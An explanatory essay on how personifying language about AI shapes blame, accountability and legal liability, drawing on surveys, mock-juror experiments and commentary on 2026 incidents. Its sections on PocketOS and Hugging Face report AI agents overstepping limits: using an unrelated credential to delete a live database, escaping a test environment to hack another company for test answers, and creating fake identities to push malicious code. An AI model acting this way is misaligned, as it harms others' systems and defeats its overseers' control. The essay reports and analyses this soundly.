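| Their organisation has more than 10,000 employees | 31% | 17% |
| They are managers, not directors or executives | 43% | 30% |
| Their organisation presents AI as a teammate | 51% | 24% |
| Their organisation presents AI as a tool | 76% | 56% |
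| Their organisation discourages the use of AI | 18% | 9% |

The last row is odd, because organisations that put AI agents on their charts should be less likely to discourage AI. Perhaps they discourage staff from using unapproved products. Or some managers may tend to agree with any survey statement, in which case the subgroup includes people whose organisations don't list agents.

Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or organisation size could explain the subgroup's results, and concluded that none produced the same pattern. They don't report a similar check for seniority, although junior managers may be quicker to ask for a second opinion.

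In smaller organisations, the ALEX-3 description moved about 6 points of accountability away from the manager and about 6 towards the AI system. In organisations with more than 1,000 employees, it had neither effect. This is puzzling because, if the label matters due to formal status, the shift should have been larger in big organisations, which are more likely to list agents.

### Why a place on the chart might matter

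Wiles and colleagues nevertheless favour formal status as the explanation. They argue that the label "AI employee" means little to a manager who has only used AI as a personal aid, but becomes credible where agents have set tasks and a place on the organisation chart. The manager may then treat an agent's draft as someone else's work to supervise, and feel less need to check every line. Wiles told HCAMag that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but people who call the spreadsheet Steve might come to think that Steve made it.

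Delegation alone doesn't seem to explain the weaker checking. In organisations that list agents, managers who thought a human had done the work were, if anything, more accurate than the tool group and less likely to request a review. A human subordinate can explain a draft, learn from criticism and suffer if the manager overlooks a mistake, so managers may feel they owe a person's work more attention.

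The experiment can't establish that formal status caused the difference, because Wiles and colleagues randomised only the description of the drafter, not the managers' workplaces. Managers who already work with agents listed on an organisation chart may have learned that the agents are usually accurate, or that another department is responsible for them. A company could test whether formal status has this effect by adding agents to the organisation charts of randomly chosen departments without changing the agents' work.

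Wiles and colleagues also describe an "accountability wedge", a gap between the party people see as responsible and the party that can be held responsible. They asked one manager whose fault it is when the AI makes a mistake. The manager said nobody would penalise the AI or withhold its bonus, but "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

Their imaginary AI employee, an accounts agent called Heath Ledger, shows how this could cause trouble. Heath Ledger has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but it can't release a payment until a human manager signs. If it recommends paying a fraudulent invoice and the manager approves, the manager may feel that Heath Ledger made the mistake, but the employer can discipline only the manager. Many workplaces may not have decided in advance who is responsible. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton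 study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when increasingly autonomous AI systems go wrong.

### The case for managing agents like staff

Some management experts recommend treating agents more like employees. Fuller (2026) argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* that companies are missing AI's value because they haven't reorganised work around it. Fuller would give each agent a defined role, clear limits and regular evaluation, and would make accountability explicit. This should help leaders decide which work to give to people and which to machines, and help staff understand what an agent contributes. Companies would introduce agents gradually and keep humans responsible for oversight and risk.

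The experiment hardly tests Fuller's proposal. ALEX-3 had a name, a manager and a place on the organisational chart, but the description didn't mention any limits on its authority, evaluation of its work or a person who would answer for its errors. Wiles and colleagues changed what managers read about the drafter, while Fuller wants to change how companies supervise agents. A company could follow or ignore Fuller's advice whatever it calls the software. The two positions are also closer than their headlines suggest, since both would make a named person accountable for each agent.

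The experiment offers some evidence on whether treating agents like employees improves adoption. The ALEX-3 description raised the share of managers who felt comfortable managing an AI employee from 58 to about 69 per cent. It did not increase their interest in adopting AI tools, but about 89 per cent of the tool group were already interested, which left little room for an increase.

*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a registered study of a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. The firm will randomly choose half of the employees to receive credit for the agents they create, through recognition and promotion opportunities. In another part of the experiment, the firm will vary whether it combines similar agents. Neither part compares calling the agents "coworkers" with calling them "tools", so the study may show what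 encourages people to build such agents, but not whether the name makes them check the agents' work less carefully.

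## How do companies, officials and the press word harm involving AI?

Most people learn about AI failures from the news, so the experiments on wording matter in practice only if journalists, companies and officials use the wording that researchers have tested. Several teams have counted how often they do, but these counts don't show whether the wording changes anyone's judgment.

### How common is personifying language?

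Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured it without drawing up a list of suspect words. They collected sentences that mention something technical, such as "the model" or "the algorithm", and blanked out that phrase. A language model then estimated which pronouns would fit the gap. The score compares human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", with non-human ones, such as "it":

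score = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

At a score of 0, a human pronoun and a non-human one are equally likely. At 1, the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. A sentence about algorithms that "picked up on racial biases" scored high, while one about Microsoft's bet on OpenAI's language models, in which Microsoft was the one acting, scored low.

By this measure, research abstracts in computer science and statistics became more personifying between 2007 and 2023. News headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts but showed no reliable rise. Most of the writing still treats the technology as a thing. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun.

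Other researchers have had people read the texts. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) recruited three annotators to sort the claims in 49 news articles from the BBC, the New York Times and the Register. They classed a claim that a model "knows" or "says" something as explicitly anthropomorphic, and a claim that it "learnt" something as ambiguous, because an expert would read the verb as a technical term and a lay reader might not. A larger study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, 1,631 of them mainly about language models.

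| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shardlow and colleagues | Articles with any personifying claim | 88% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | Articles with at least one explicit claim | 47% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | Claims that were explicit | 7% |
| *Generative AI, large language models* | Articles on language models that present them as agents | 46% |
| *Generative AI, large language models* | Articles on language models that present them as agents with minds | 9% |

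The practice looks more common when counted by article than by claim. Few of the claims in the 49 news articles were explicit, but each article contained about 15 claims, so a reader would often meet an explicit case somewhere in an article. How common it looks also depends on the form. Journalists often described a language model as doing something but seldom as thinking, and the study of the 15 outlets found no article that described one as having feelings.

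Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied mental verbs in news writing from around the world and were surprised by how rarely writers described AI in human terms, according to News From The States. When they read the verbs in context, even "learns" did not always imply that the technology was like a person.

The experiments therefore differ in how closely they resemble the news. Petersen and Almor's story about Dr. A.I. mostly changed the grammar, using a form readers often see. Joo's description of Tay, which gave the AI a dog and a favourite film, is much further from ordinary reporting.

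Counting phrases also doesn't show why journalists chose them. In the coverage from 2022 to 2024, some personifying language repeated companies' marketing, some was shorthand, and some was hostile, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". Explicit resistance to personification was uncommon. Only about 6 per cent of the sentences with a language model as their subject used a negation to deny it agency.

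These figures describe AI news in general and stop at 2024, while the argument about blame concerns reports of harm. The evidence on those reports consists of individual cases, many of which critics chose to make a point. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, list five headlines they consider misleading, including "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself". Only one of the five names a company, but the lawyers picked the headlines as bad examples, so the proportion is weak evidence about headlines overall.

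### When the chatbot explains itself

People now ask chatbots for explanations, as they would ask a person who caused harm. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. After X temporarily suspended Grok's account, users asked the chatbot what had happened and got inconsistent answers. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji recount that Musk then posted that "it was just a dumb error" and that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

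Musk made a useful correction when he told users to disregard the chatbot's account of itself. But "a dumb error", much like "the candle toppled" in the restaurant story, leaves out who did it, so readers still didn't know who had made the mistake.

Headlines reporting that Grok "apologised" for sexualised images raise the same problem. A reader can't tell from the verb whether anyone at xAI had apologised or agreed to change the product. People affected by harm may also treat the chatbot as the party that should answer for it. One mother asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son's conversations with it became manic and delusional. It produced long replies worded as if it were reflecting on how it had failed him. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji object that such text follows the pattern of error analysis without any insight into what went wrong.

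The PocketOS case also involved a "confession". In late April 2026 a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the main database and its backups at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit an obstacle while working in a test area and used a credential from an unrelated file to get past it. Afterwards it produced a list of the principles it had violated.

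In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, an article on the site of the consultancy Seikouri, Brinsa (2026) writes that most headlines described the PocketOS incident as an AI gone rogue, but stresses a more ordinary explanation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent could reach a credential that allowed it to delete live data, and the cloud provider's platform did not ask for a second confirmation. Listing the rules the agent broke does not explain either weakness.

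At least four companies had a part in this. PocketOS was both deployer and victim, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, and the cloud provider ran the platform. A headline with "rogue AI" as its subject doesn't help readers divide responsibility among them. Yet such wording is hard to avoid, even for people who dislike it. Brinsa lists "decide" first among the conveniently human verbs people use about software, then writes that the agent "decided on its own to fix" its problem.

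### Agents on other people's systems

In the largest cases of 2026, AI agents acted on computers outside the companies testing them. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test. In September, OpenAI reported more incidents in which its agents had accessed outside databases, including government databases in Australia and the United States.

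*Going rogue* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Several critics and commentators have quoted what companies, officials and the press said about these events. *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) quotes OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and the New York Times. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes Reuters, and thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress who had introduced a bill on the subject.

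| Who | Wording | Where the maker appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "AI agents in our research environment sent training and evaluation data" | As owner of the environment |
| Altman | "our agents' use of internet access" | As owner of the agents |
| New York Times | OpenAI's systems "resorted to hacking techniques" | As owner of the systems |
| Reuters | "the rogue agent that began escaping on July 9" | Not in the sentence |
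| AI Security Institute | "an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project" | Not in the sentence |
| Lieu | a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" | In brackets, in the name of the incident |

Everyone in the table described the AI system as the one that acted, including an official who wanted stricter rules and reporters with no reason to protect OpenAI. So did employees of a rival company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that OpenAI's agents "worked in secret" and displayed "a kind of selflessness". The use of such wording by critics, competitors and regulators suggests that corporate self-defence is not the main reason for it, though a company may well benefit from it.

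In the same sentence of its post, OpenAI added that the agents sent the data "when they shouldn't have". This agentive framing attaches the fault to the agents, although the phrase "our research environment" shows that they were OpenAI's. Elsewhere the company accepted more of the responsibility. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had spotted warning signs months before the Hugging Face attack and failed to act on them. Altman also conceded that the company had not published its findings as fast as it would have liked. But a person who saw only the post about the data would have learned what the agents did and not that OpenAI had failed to act on the warning signs.

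### What "rogue" leaves out

Critics mainly object that "rogue" hides human choices. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* lists several that OpenAI made before the Hugging Face attack. The company turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them some tasks that no model had ever solved, left them an indirect route to the internet, and did not monitor what they did. Turning off the safety mechanisms was part of the test, which was meant to find out how well the models could hack, but it made the other precautions more important. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed among themselves.

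Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks that humanlike descriptions shield such blunders from scrutiny and even win OpenAI admiration. Wasserziehr argues more generally in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can avoid responsibility. Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted by Ahmed, calls the result "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business customer and user can each blame somebody else. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has said that he will resist "anthropomorphizing".

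Companies can also use the word "rogue". Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued that society will need powerful AI "to protect against rogue agents in real time". Pachocki added that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. "Rogue agents" sounds like an outside enemy, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

Higgins goes further and argues that the word "rogue" is false. Higgins defines going rogue as independently deciding to do something prohibited, and says OpenAI does not appear to have prohibited its agents from hacking outside servers. The evidence for that claim is thin, because Higgins infers it largely from Altman's remark about a review of the agents' "use of internet access", which doesn't address what the agents were forbidden to do.

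The definition also fits some cases better than Higgins allows. The PocketOS agent broke explicit rules. Cybernetic Forests reproduces a log from the Hugging Face case in which an agent described the break-in as "outside intended scope", then continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. One can conclude that the act went beyond what OpenAI intended without believing that the agent understood this as a person would.

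"Rogue" therefore means that a system did something its makers had not asked for or had forbidden, which is sometimes true, but it also suggests that they could have done little about it, which is often untrue. Some writers use the word without implying that the makers were helpless. NYU's *What Went Wrong* has "How an OpenAI Model Went Rogue" in its headline but blames competitive pressure, which gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. Other journalists rejected the word. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, responds to a July article headlined "No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue'".

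### What neutral wording leaves out

Wording without humanlike verbs can also help a company. Higgins quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that most of the activity under review "involved routine research tasks", such as opening public web pages, and takes this as evidence that the activity was far from malicious hacking. But Higgins also quotes the New York Times report that the systems turned to hacking techniques when ordinary data collection failed. The spokesperson's phrase makes the events sound much less serious than the newspaper's sentence, which presents the systems as agents.

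The defenders' best argument is that readers who are told a company's tool malfunctioned will expect an ordinary repair. They may not realise that the company had lost control of software that was pursuing a goal by means nobody had chosen. The AI Security Institute said of its own case that it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". A report that left this out would be less accurate, even if its author carefully avoided mental verbs.

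Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that agents do what their code tells them to, "just as water finds its way down a slope". The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agents had feelings, but it is weaker on the question of control. An engineer can see the slope and predict where the water will go, whereas OpenAI did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. The behaviour came from training that had rewarded the models for reaching objectives, not from a programmer's instruction to break in.

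Platformer's Casey Newton holds that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour but do not fully control them, so both sides of the argument over wording are partly right. Newton once saw more value in resisting humanlike language, because attributing intent to models risks absolving the people who built them. After the Hugging Face attack, Newton thought arguments over terms had become a way to avoid thinking about the danger.

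Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, adds that humanlike descriptions help people predict what agents will do. Saying that the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king is a more useful explanation of a move than saying that it is multiplying numbers. Likewise, someone who thought of OpenAI's agents as roughly like people would be less surprised that they divided up work and persuaded one another to help. Goedecke denies that such descriptions excuse the company. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without first proving that the interns had no minds.

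The comparison with interns is imperfect because people know that an employer is responsible for its interns, but may be less sure who is responsible for an agent, particularly when one company makes the model, another builds the product and a third deploys it. Goedecke's point is strongest where one company did all three, as with OpenAI.

### "Secret AI civilizations"

The dispute peaked over one retelling of the Hugging Face attack. On 29 August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) to explain two long technical reports in "plain English", one from OpenAI and one from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Patel wrote that three "secret AI civilizations" had risen and fallen at OpenAI while humans remained largely unaware of "the conspiracy". He wrote that agents "died" and called some of them "brave comrades".

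Seth called the account "dangerously misleading" and gave three reasons in a post that Marcus reprints in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). The language distracts attention from lax testing arrangements, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Only the first reason concerns blame. Olson agreed with it, writing that the danger was real "but the failures were human". In a comment quoted in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the economist Christian Catalini also wanted people to focus on the training, writing that "there's no evil intent" because the agents were solving the kind of problem that people had repeatedly trained them to solve.

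Patel replied in an addendum that it made no sense to avoid the language of intention when describing behaviour that is "difficult to make sense of without these concepts". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped research the essay, told Axios it was "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language. Mallen compared earlier cheating by AI systems to students looking at an answer sheet, and this incident to a whole class secretly trying to break into the teacher's office.

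These replies defend some of Patel's words better than others. "Collaborated" and "hid" describe what the agents did, and avoiding them would require long, awkward substitutes. "Felt", "died" and "brave" imply an inner life that isn't needed to describe the events and for which, as Olson points out, there is no evidence. Both sides often treated the two groups of words as one, with critics attacking the emotional words and defenders justifying the verbs of action. The news study of 2022 to 2024 found no emotional descriptions of language models, so Patel's essay was unusual in using them.

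*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) found that people at the same company disagreed about describing AI in human terms. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", which could make people think the systems more passive than they are. At OpenAI, a researcher known as Roon favoured humanlike descriptions, but Altman, the chief executive, insisted that the technology is a tool. If humanlike descriptions reliably protected the company, one might expect Altman to prefer them.

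Patel's essay places the events "at OpenAI" in its first sentence. Patel soon calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and explains that the company sometimes gives models impossible tasks by accident. Someone on social media who saw only the line about secret civilizations would not learn of this human failing.

Seth predicts that the dramatic language will distract readers from the company's failings, and Goedecke sees no reason to expect that. Nobody in the exchange tested this. Seth and Olson read the essay and still blamed OpenAI, but they already knew who had run the tests. The closest evidence is from a study by Hou and colleagues, in which alarming articles hardly changed how readers ranked developers, though those readers were judging other incidents.

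## If people blame the AI system, who ends up paying?

A newspaper reader can blame Mia for the overdose, but a court has to decide who pays for the father's nine days in hospital, and a chatbot has no money. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems to dogs, which can injure people but which the law treats as objects with no legal obligations. Any fault that people assign to the AI system therefore has to pass to someone else before the victim can be compensated for it. The victim loses nothing if it passes to the company, but it could also pass to the user, who may be unable to pay, or to the victim.

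### Dividing the fault three times

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment that traced where this fault goes. They had 199 American adults act as mock jurors, each judging two of four stories about unintended harm. Every story involved a loss of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan shares fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to extract money from her husband.
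- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet plan despite its warning, fasts on a friend's advice and ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces excerpts for strangers, and the author loses a book deal.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

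Jurors first divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 points among the other three. In the last phase, jurors learned how the law would convert their figures into money, and a calculator showed the sums as they typed.

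Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They blamed it much more often for the leaked manuscript (40 per cent of judgments) and the data loss (37 per cent) than for the fake kidnapping (16 per cent) or the weight-loss plan (10 per cent).

One juror gave the AI system 65 points for deleting the data and spared the company that made it because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the system 35 points but added that it could only delete files if the deployer's settings allowed it. Only the first juror treated the system's independence as an excuse for its maker.

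### Where the machine's share went

Three jurors divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, with 10 points for the author, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the editor and 15 for the AI system. They disagreed about what to do with the 15 points once the AI system was out of the case. The table shows their new figures and what the author would recover if the law subtracted the author's own share of fault and made each defendant pay only its own share:

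| Juror | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | Author recovers | Author recovers if the editor can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

P167 gave all 15 extra points to the deployer. P099 kept the other parties' proportions the same by multiplying each share by 100/85. P033 instead took 10 points away from the deployer and gave 15 more to the author and 10 more to the editor.

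Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share reaches someone other than the deployer. They measure it against two references. Under the absolute reference, the deployer should absorb the whole share, as in P167's answer. If the AI system had *a* points and the deployer's share then changed by *d*, the leakage is *a* − *d*. For P033 that is 15 − (−10), or 25 points. Under the proportional reference, everyone's share should grow in proportion, as in P099's answer. The deployer would then get 47 points, but P033 gave it 30, so the leakage is 17 points.

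P033's second thoughts cost the author $15,000 measured against the absolute reference and about $13,200 measured against the proportional one. If the editor had no money, those costs would be $25,000 and about $17,000, respectively.

Jurors gave the AI system some fault in 97 judgments, each being one juror's view of one story. By the absolute reference, fault leaked in 71 of them (73 per cent): to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional reference, it leaked in only 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The other two judgments are excluded because they gave the AI system all 100 points, leaving nothing to rescale.

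The higher figure includes some cases that few people would call unfair. In the stories about the kidnapping and the diet, the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm, so a juror had good reason not to give the deployer the machine's share of the fault. The published percentages imply that 25 of the 97 judgments came from those stories. Even if fault leaked in all 25, it must have leaked in at least 46 of the other 72.

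The lower figure also has problems. Every juror received the same instruction about the AI system, and no comparison group simply divided the fault a second time, so some of the leakage may be jurors changing their minds. The leakage also includes jurors who split the AI system's share equally. A juror who gave 5 of its 15 points to each party would have raised the author's share to 15, about 3 points above the proportional figure, and the study would have counted that as a leak to the victim.

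### Who should carry the machine's share?

The gap between 73 and 27 per cent comes mostly from a moral disagreement. About 45 judgments assigned extra fault to the victim or user, but no more than rescaling would. Whether these count as leaks depends on whether the deployer should answer for everything its system does.

One argument for making a company pay for its AI system's mistakes is that employers are already liable for their staff's. If a company paid less when software made the mistake, it would have a reason to replace people with software. A company can also insure itself and spread the cost among its customers, which an injured person can't do. One juror, P092, reached the same view without the legal analogy: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

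The case for rescaling rests on comparing the AI system to a bankrupt defendant. American courts usually divide a missing defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In one California case, the remaining parties' shares rose from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80 per cent. P099 made a similar argument, writing that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

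The deployer chose to put the AI system into service, whereas a bankrupt defendant may have no connection with the others, and this weakens the comparison with bankruptcy. Rescaling also makes victims pay for some of what the machine did. The author's share rises from 10 to 11.8 points, which costs about $1,800, although the author did nothing more. But the absolute reference can be harsh too, since under it the deployer pays for whatever a juror blames on the machine, even if the user misused it. Nguyen and colleagues use that reference to define leakage but do not commit to it as a rule.

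Who takes on the AI system's share of the fault can decide whether a victim gets anything. In some American states, a victim who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing. Suppose a jury would assign 45% of the fault to the victim and 10% to an AI system. If the deployer takes on that 10%, a victim who lost $100,000 recovers $55,000. If the 10% is split among the victim and the other parties in proportion to their shares, the victim's share rises to 50%, and the victim recovers nothing.

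In the last phase, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would change their findings to get around such thresholds, and they rarely did. Among jurors who learned of a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned only of rules without one. One juror cut a victim's fault from 50 to 49 points while citing the same facts. So victims can't rely on jurors to protect them from the effects of leakage, even when jurors can see the cost on the screen.

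Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect everything they are owed from any negligent deployer or user. P033's author could then recover the full $75,000 from the deployer even if the editor had no money. The author would still lose the $15,000 that shifted to the author's own share. In 23 of the 97 judgments, fault shifted only to the victim.

### What the experiment says about personification

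At the end of the study, jurors rated how much the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pleasure or pain. Jurors who gave higher ratings were only slightly more likely to blame the AI system in the story. The correlation was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling, and both could be due to chance. The results rule out correlations above about 0.3.

This counts against the simple idea that people blame a machine because they see a mind in it. It doesn't quite contradict Joo, who found such a link but asked about the particular system that had caused the harm. Two-thirds of the mock jurors also gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feeling, so there was too little variation to detect a correlation easily.

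The experiment did not vary the wording, so it can't show whether personifying language makes jurors blame the AI system more or changes who is then assigned the fault. The system was always called "GenAIZ" and had no persona or gendered pronoun. Some stories did describe it as an agent. In the data-loss story, GenAIZ "assumed" that old records were irrelevant and deleted them without asking. Jurors blamed it far more there than in the diet story, where it provided a plan and a warning, but it had also behaved much worse in the data-loss story, so the difference can't be credited to the wording.

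Wording could affect who pays if it leads jurors to shift blame to the chatbot disproportionately from one party. Suppose a juror who reads a plain report gives Larkfield 70 points and the daughter 30. If the name Mia leads the juror to give the chatbot 20 points, taken from both in proportion, the shares become 56, 24 and 20. Rescaling the first two to total 100 restores 70 and 30, so the name has no effect. But if all 20 points come from Larkfield, the shares become 50, 30 and 20, and rescaling gives 62.5 and 37.5, which shifts 7.5 points from the company to the daughter.

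The proportional measure would not detect this transfer, because its baseline is the jurors' first division. Only an experiment that gave different jurors different wordings could reveal it.

The jurors also differed from a real jury in that they all had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone. A real verdict form would not list the AI system, so asking about it may have led some people to consider blaming it.

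### The wish to punish a machine

People may want more than compensation after a harm. *Blaming Humans and Machines* mentions that people vandalised self-driving cars after one had killed a pedestrian. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 Americans about an offence in medicine or war committed by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans.

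Most participants didn't think that punishing a machine would deter it or give it what it deserved, and they opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine can't compensate anyone. They did think that machines could learn from their mistakes, so by punishment some may have meant reprogramming. They also rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54 out of 3, so people can apparently want to punish something without seeing much of a mind in it.

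Despite this wish, participants also held manufacturers and others responsible, rating each party separately. When the story described the machine as "completely autonomous" instead of supervised, they held its supervisor less responsible but the other parties more so. A manufacturer that stresses its product's autonomy may therefore help the operator's case and hurt its own. A later study, *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Cha and Lima, 2023), found that people considered both users and developers legally responsible and expected developers to pay more.

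Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, worry that victims who want to see the AI system punished may still feel wronged after a court has punished the developer. They call this a "satisfaction gap". As evidence of how strong the impulse to punish can be, they cite an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which people gave up some of their own reward so that a computer program that had cheated them would get less. The participants later recognised that money meant nothing to the program.

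But momentary spite in a laboratory game is weak evidence of how a victim feels after winning damages. Lima and colleagues suggested testing whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish the machine. Five years later, Ungless and colleagues still found hardly any research on what would satisfy victims.

### The nearest human operator

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault but the driver might face charges. Investigators then found that Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking did not work while that software was in control. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, as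 *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to explain how an operator can take the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technology. The operator may still be at fault. For example, the safety driver in this case may have been watching a television programme. Elish objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

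Unlike "rogue AI", the phrase makes the machine look faultless, but it can draw attention away from the company just as well. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known ice could block the plane's speed sensors and had begun to replace them.

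Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the New York Times ran a headline about a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became public only after long inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Operators are more likely to become moral crumple zones when the press needs an explanation within days.

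Elish selected a few famous accidents, so these cases can't show how common the pattern is. They also concern how the public saw the accidents, not who was legally liable. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence from 1,801 people. Participants read about a team of two at a bank that made a harmful mistake with loans, with nothing to indicate which of them was at fault, and used a slider to divide the responsibility. They assigned between 7 and 14 points more to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was human. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human on the team.

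Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI system as less free to choose, and so see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the experiment that tested this, perceived freedom accounted for a little under half of the effect. Mind perception did not explain it. The researchers didn't register the experiments in advance. Participants also couldn't use the slider to blame the bank or the software's developer, so the results can't show whether either of them escaped blame.

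These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wiles and colleagues, in whose study some managers gave themselves less accountability when an "AI employee" had drafted the documents. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. People could assign more responsibility to an AI system with a job title than to a tool, but still less than to a human colleague.

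Nguyen and colleagues see a resemblance between blame leakage and Elish's idea, but in their study people other than the operator also took on the machine's share of the blame. By the absolute reference, fault leaked to the user in 48 of the 97 judgments and to the victim in 40. Larkfield's chatbot has no safety driver, and the people nearest to it were the daughter who typed the question and the father who took the dose.

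## Can personifying an AI system change a company's legal liability?

The father in the Larkfield story couldn't sue Mia, however often the newspaper wrote that Mia told his daughter the dose was safe, because an AI system is not a legal person. A court would still have to trace the chatbot's output to people or companies, even if everyone called it "she". But courts and regulators also consider what a company led people to expect, and a name, a job title or an advertisement can be evidence of that, usually against the company.

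### An employee or a product?

The father's simplest claim is that Larkfield itself was careless, perhaps because nobody there tested the chatbot on questions about doses. He would have to prove that, and a company that had taken sensible precautions might win. He could avoid having to prove carelessness by arguing that the chatbot should be treated like an employee, whose employer has to pay for mistakes made at work, or like a product, whose maker has to pay for defects.

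| Route | What the father must show | Does it help the company that the chatbot "acted on its own"? |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own carelessness | Larkfield failed to take reasonable care | Yes, if nobody could have foreseen the reply |
| Employee | An employee who gave the same answer at work would have been at fault | Only if the act had nothing to do with the job |
| Product | The software was defective and the defect injured him | Rarely |

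Treating the chatbot as an employee can therefore increase a company's liability. If a pharmacy assistant had typed the same dose, Larkfield would have to pay even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the assistant well. Presenting Mia as a "virtual nurse" lets the father's lawyer argue that Larkfield should be liable for Mia as it would be for a nurse, and that the advice should have been as good as a nurse's. A judge might well reject this argument because software doesn't become an employee when a website gives it a job title.

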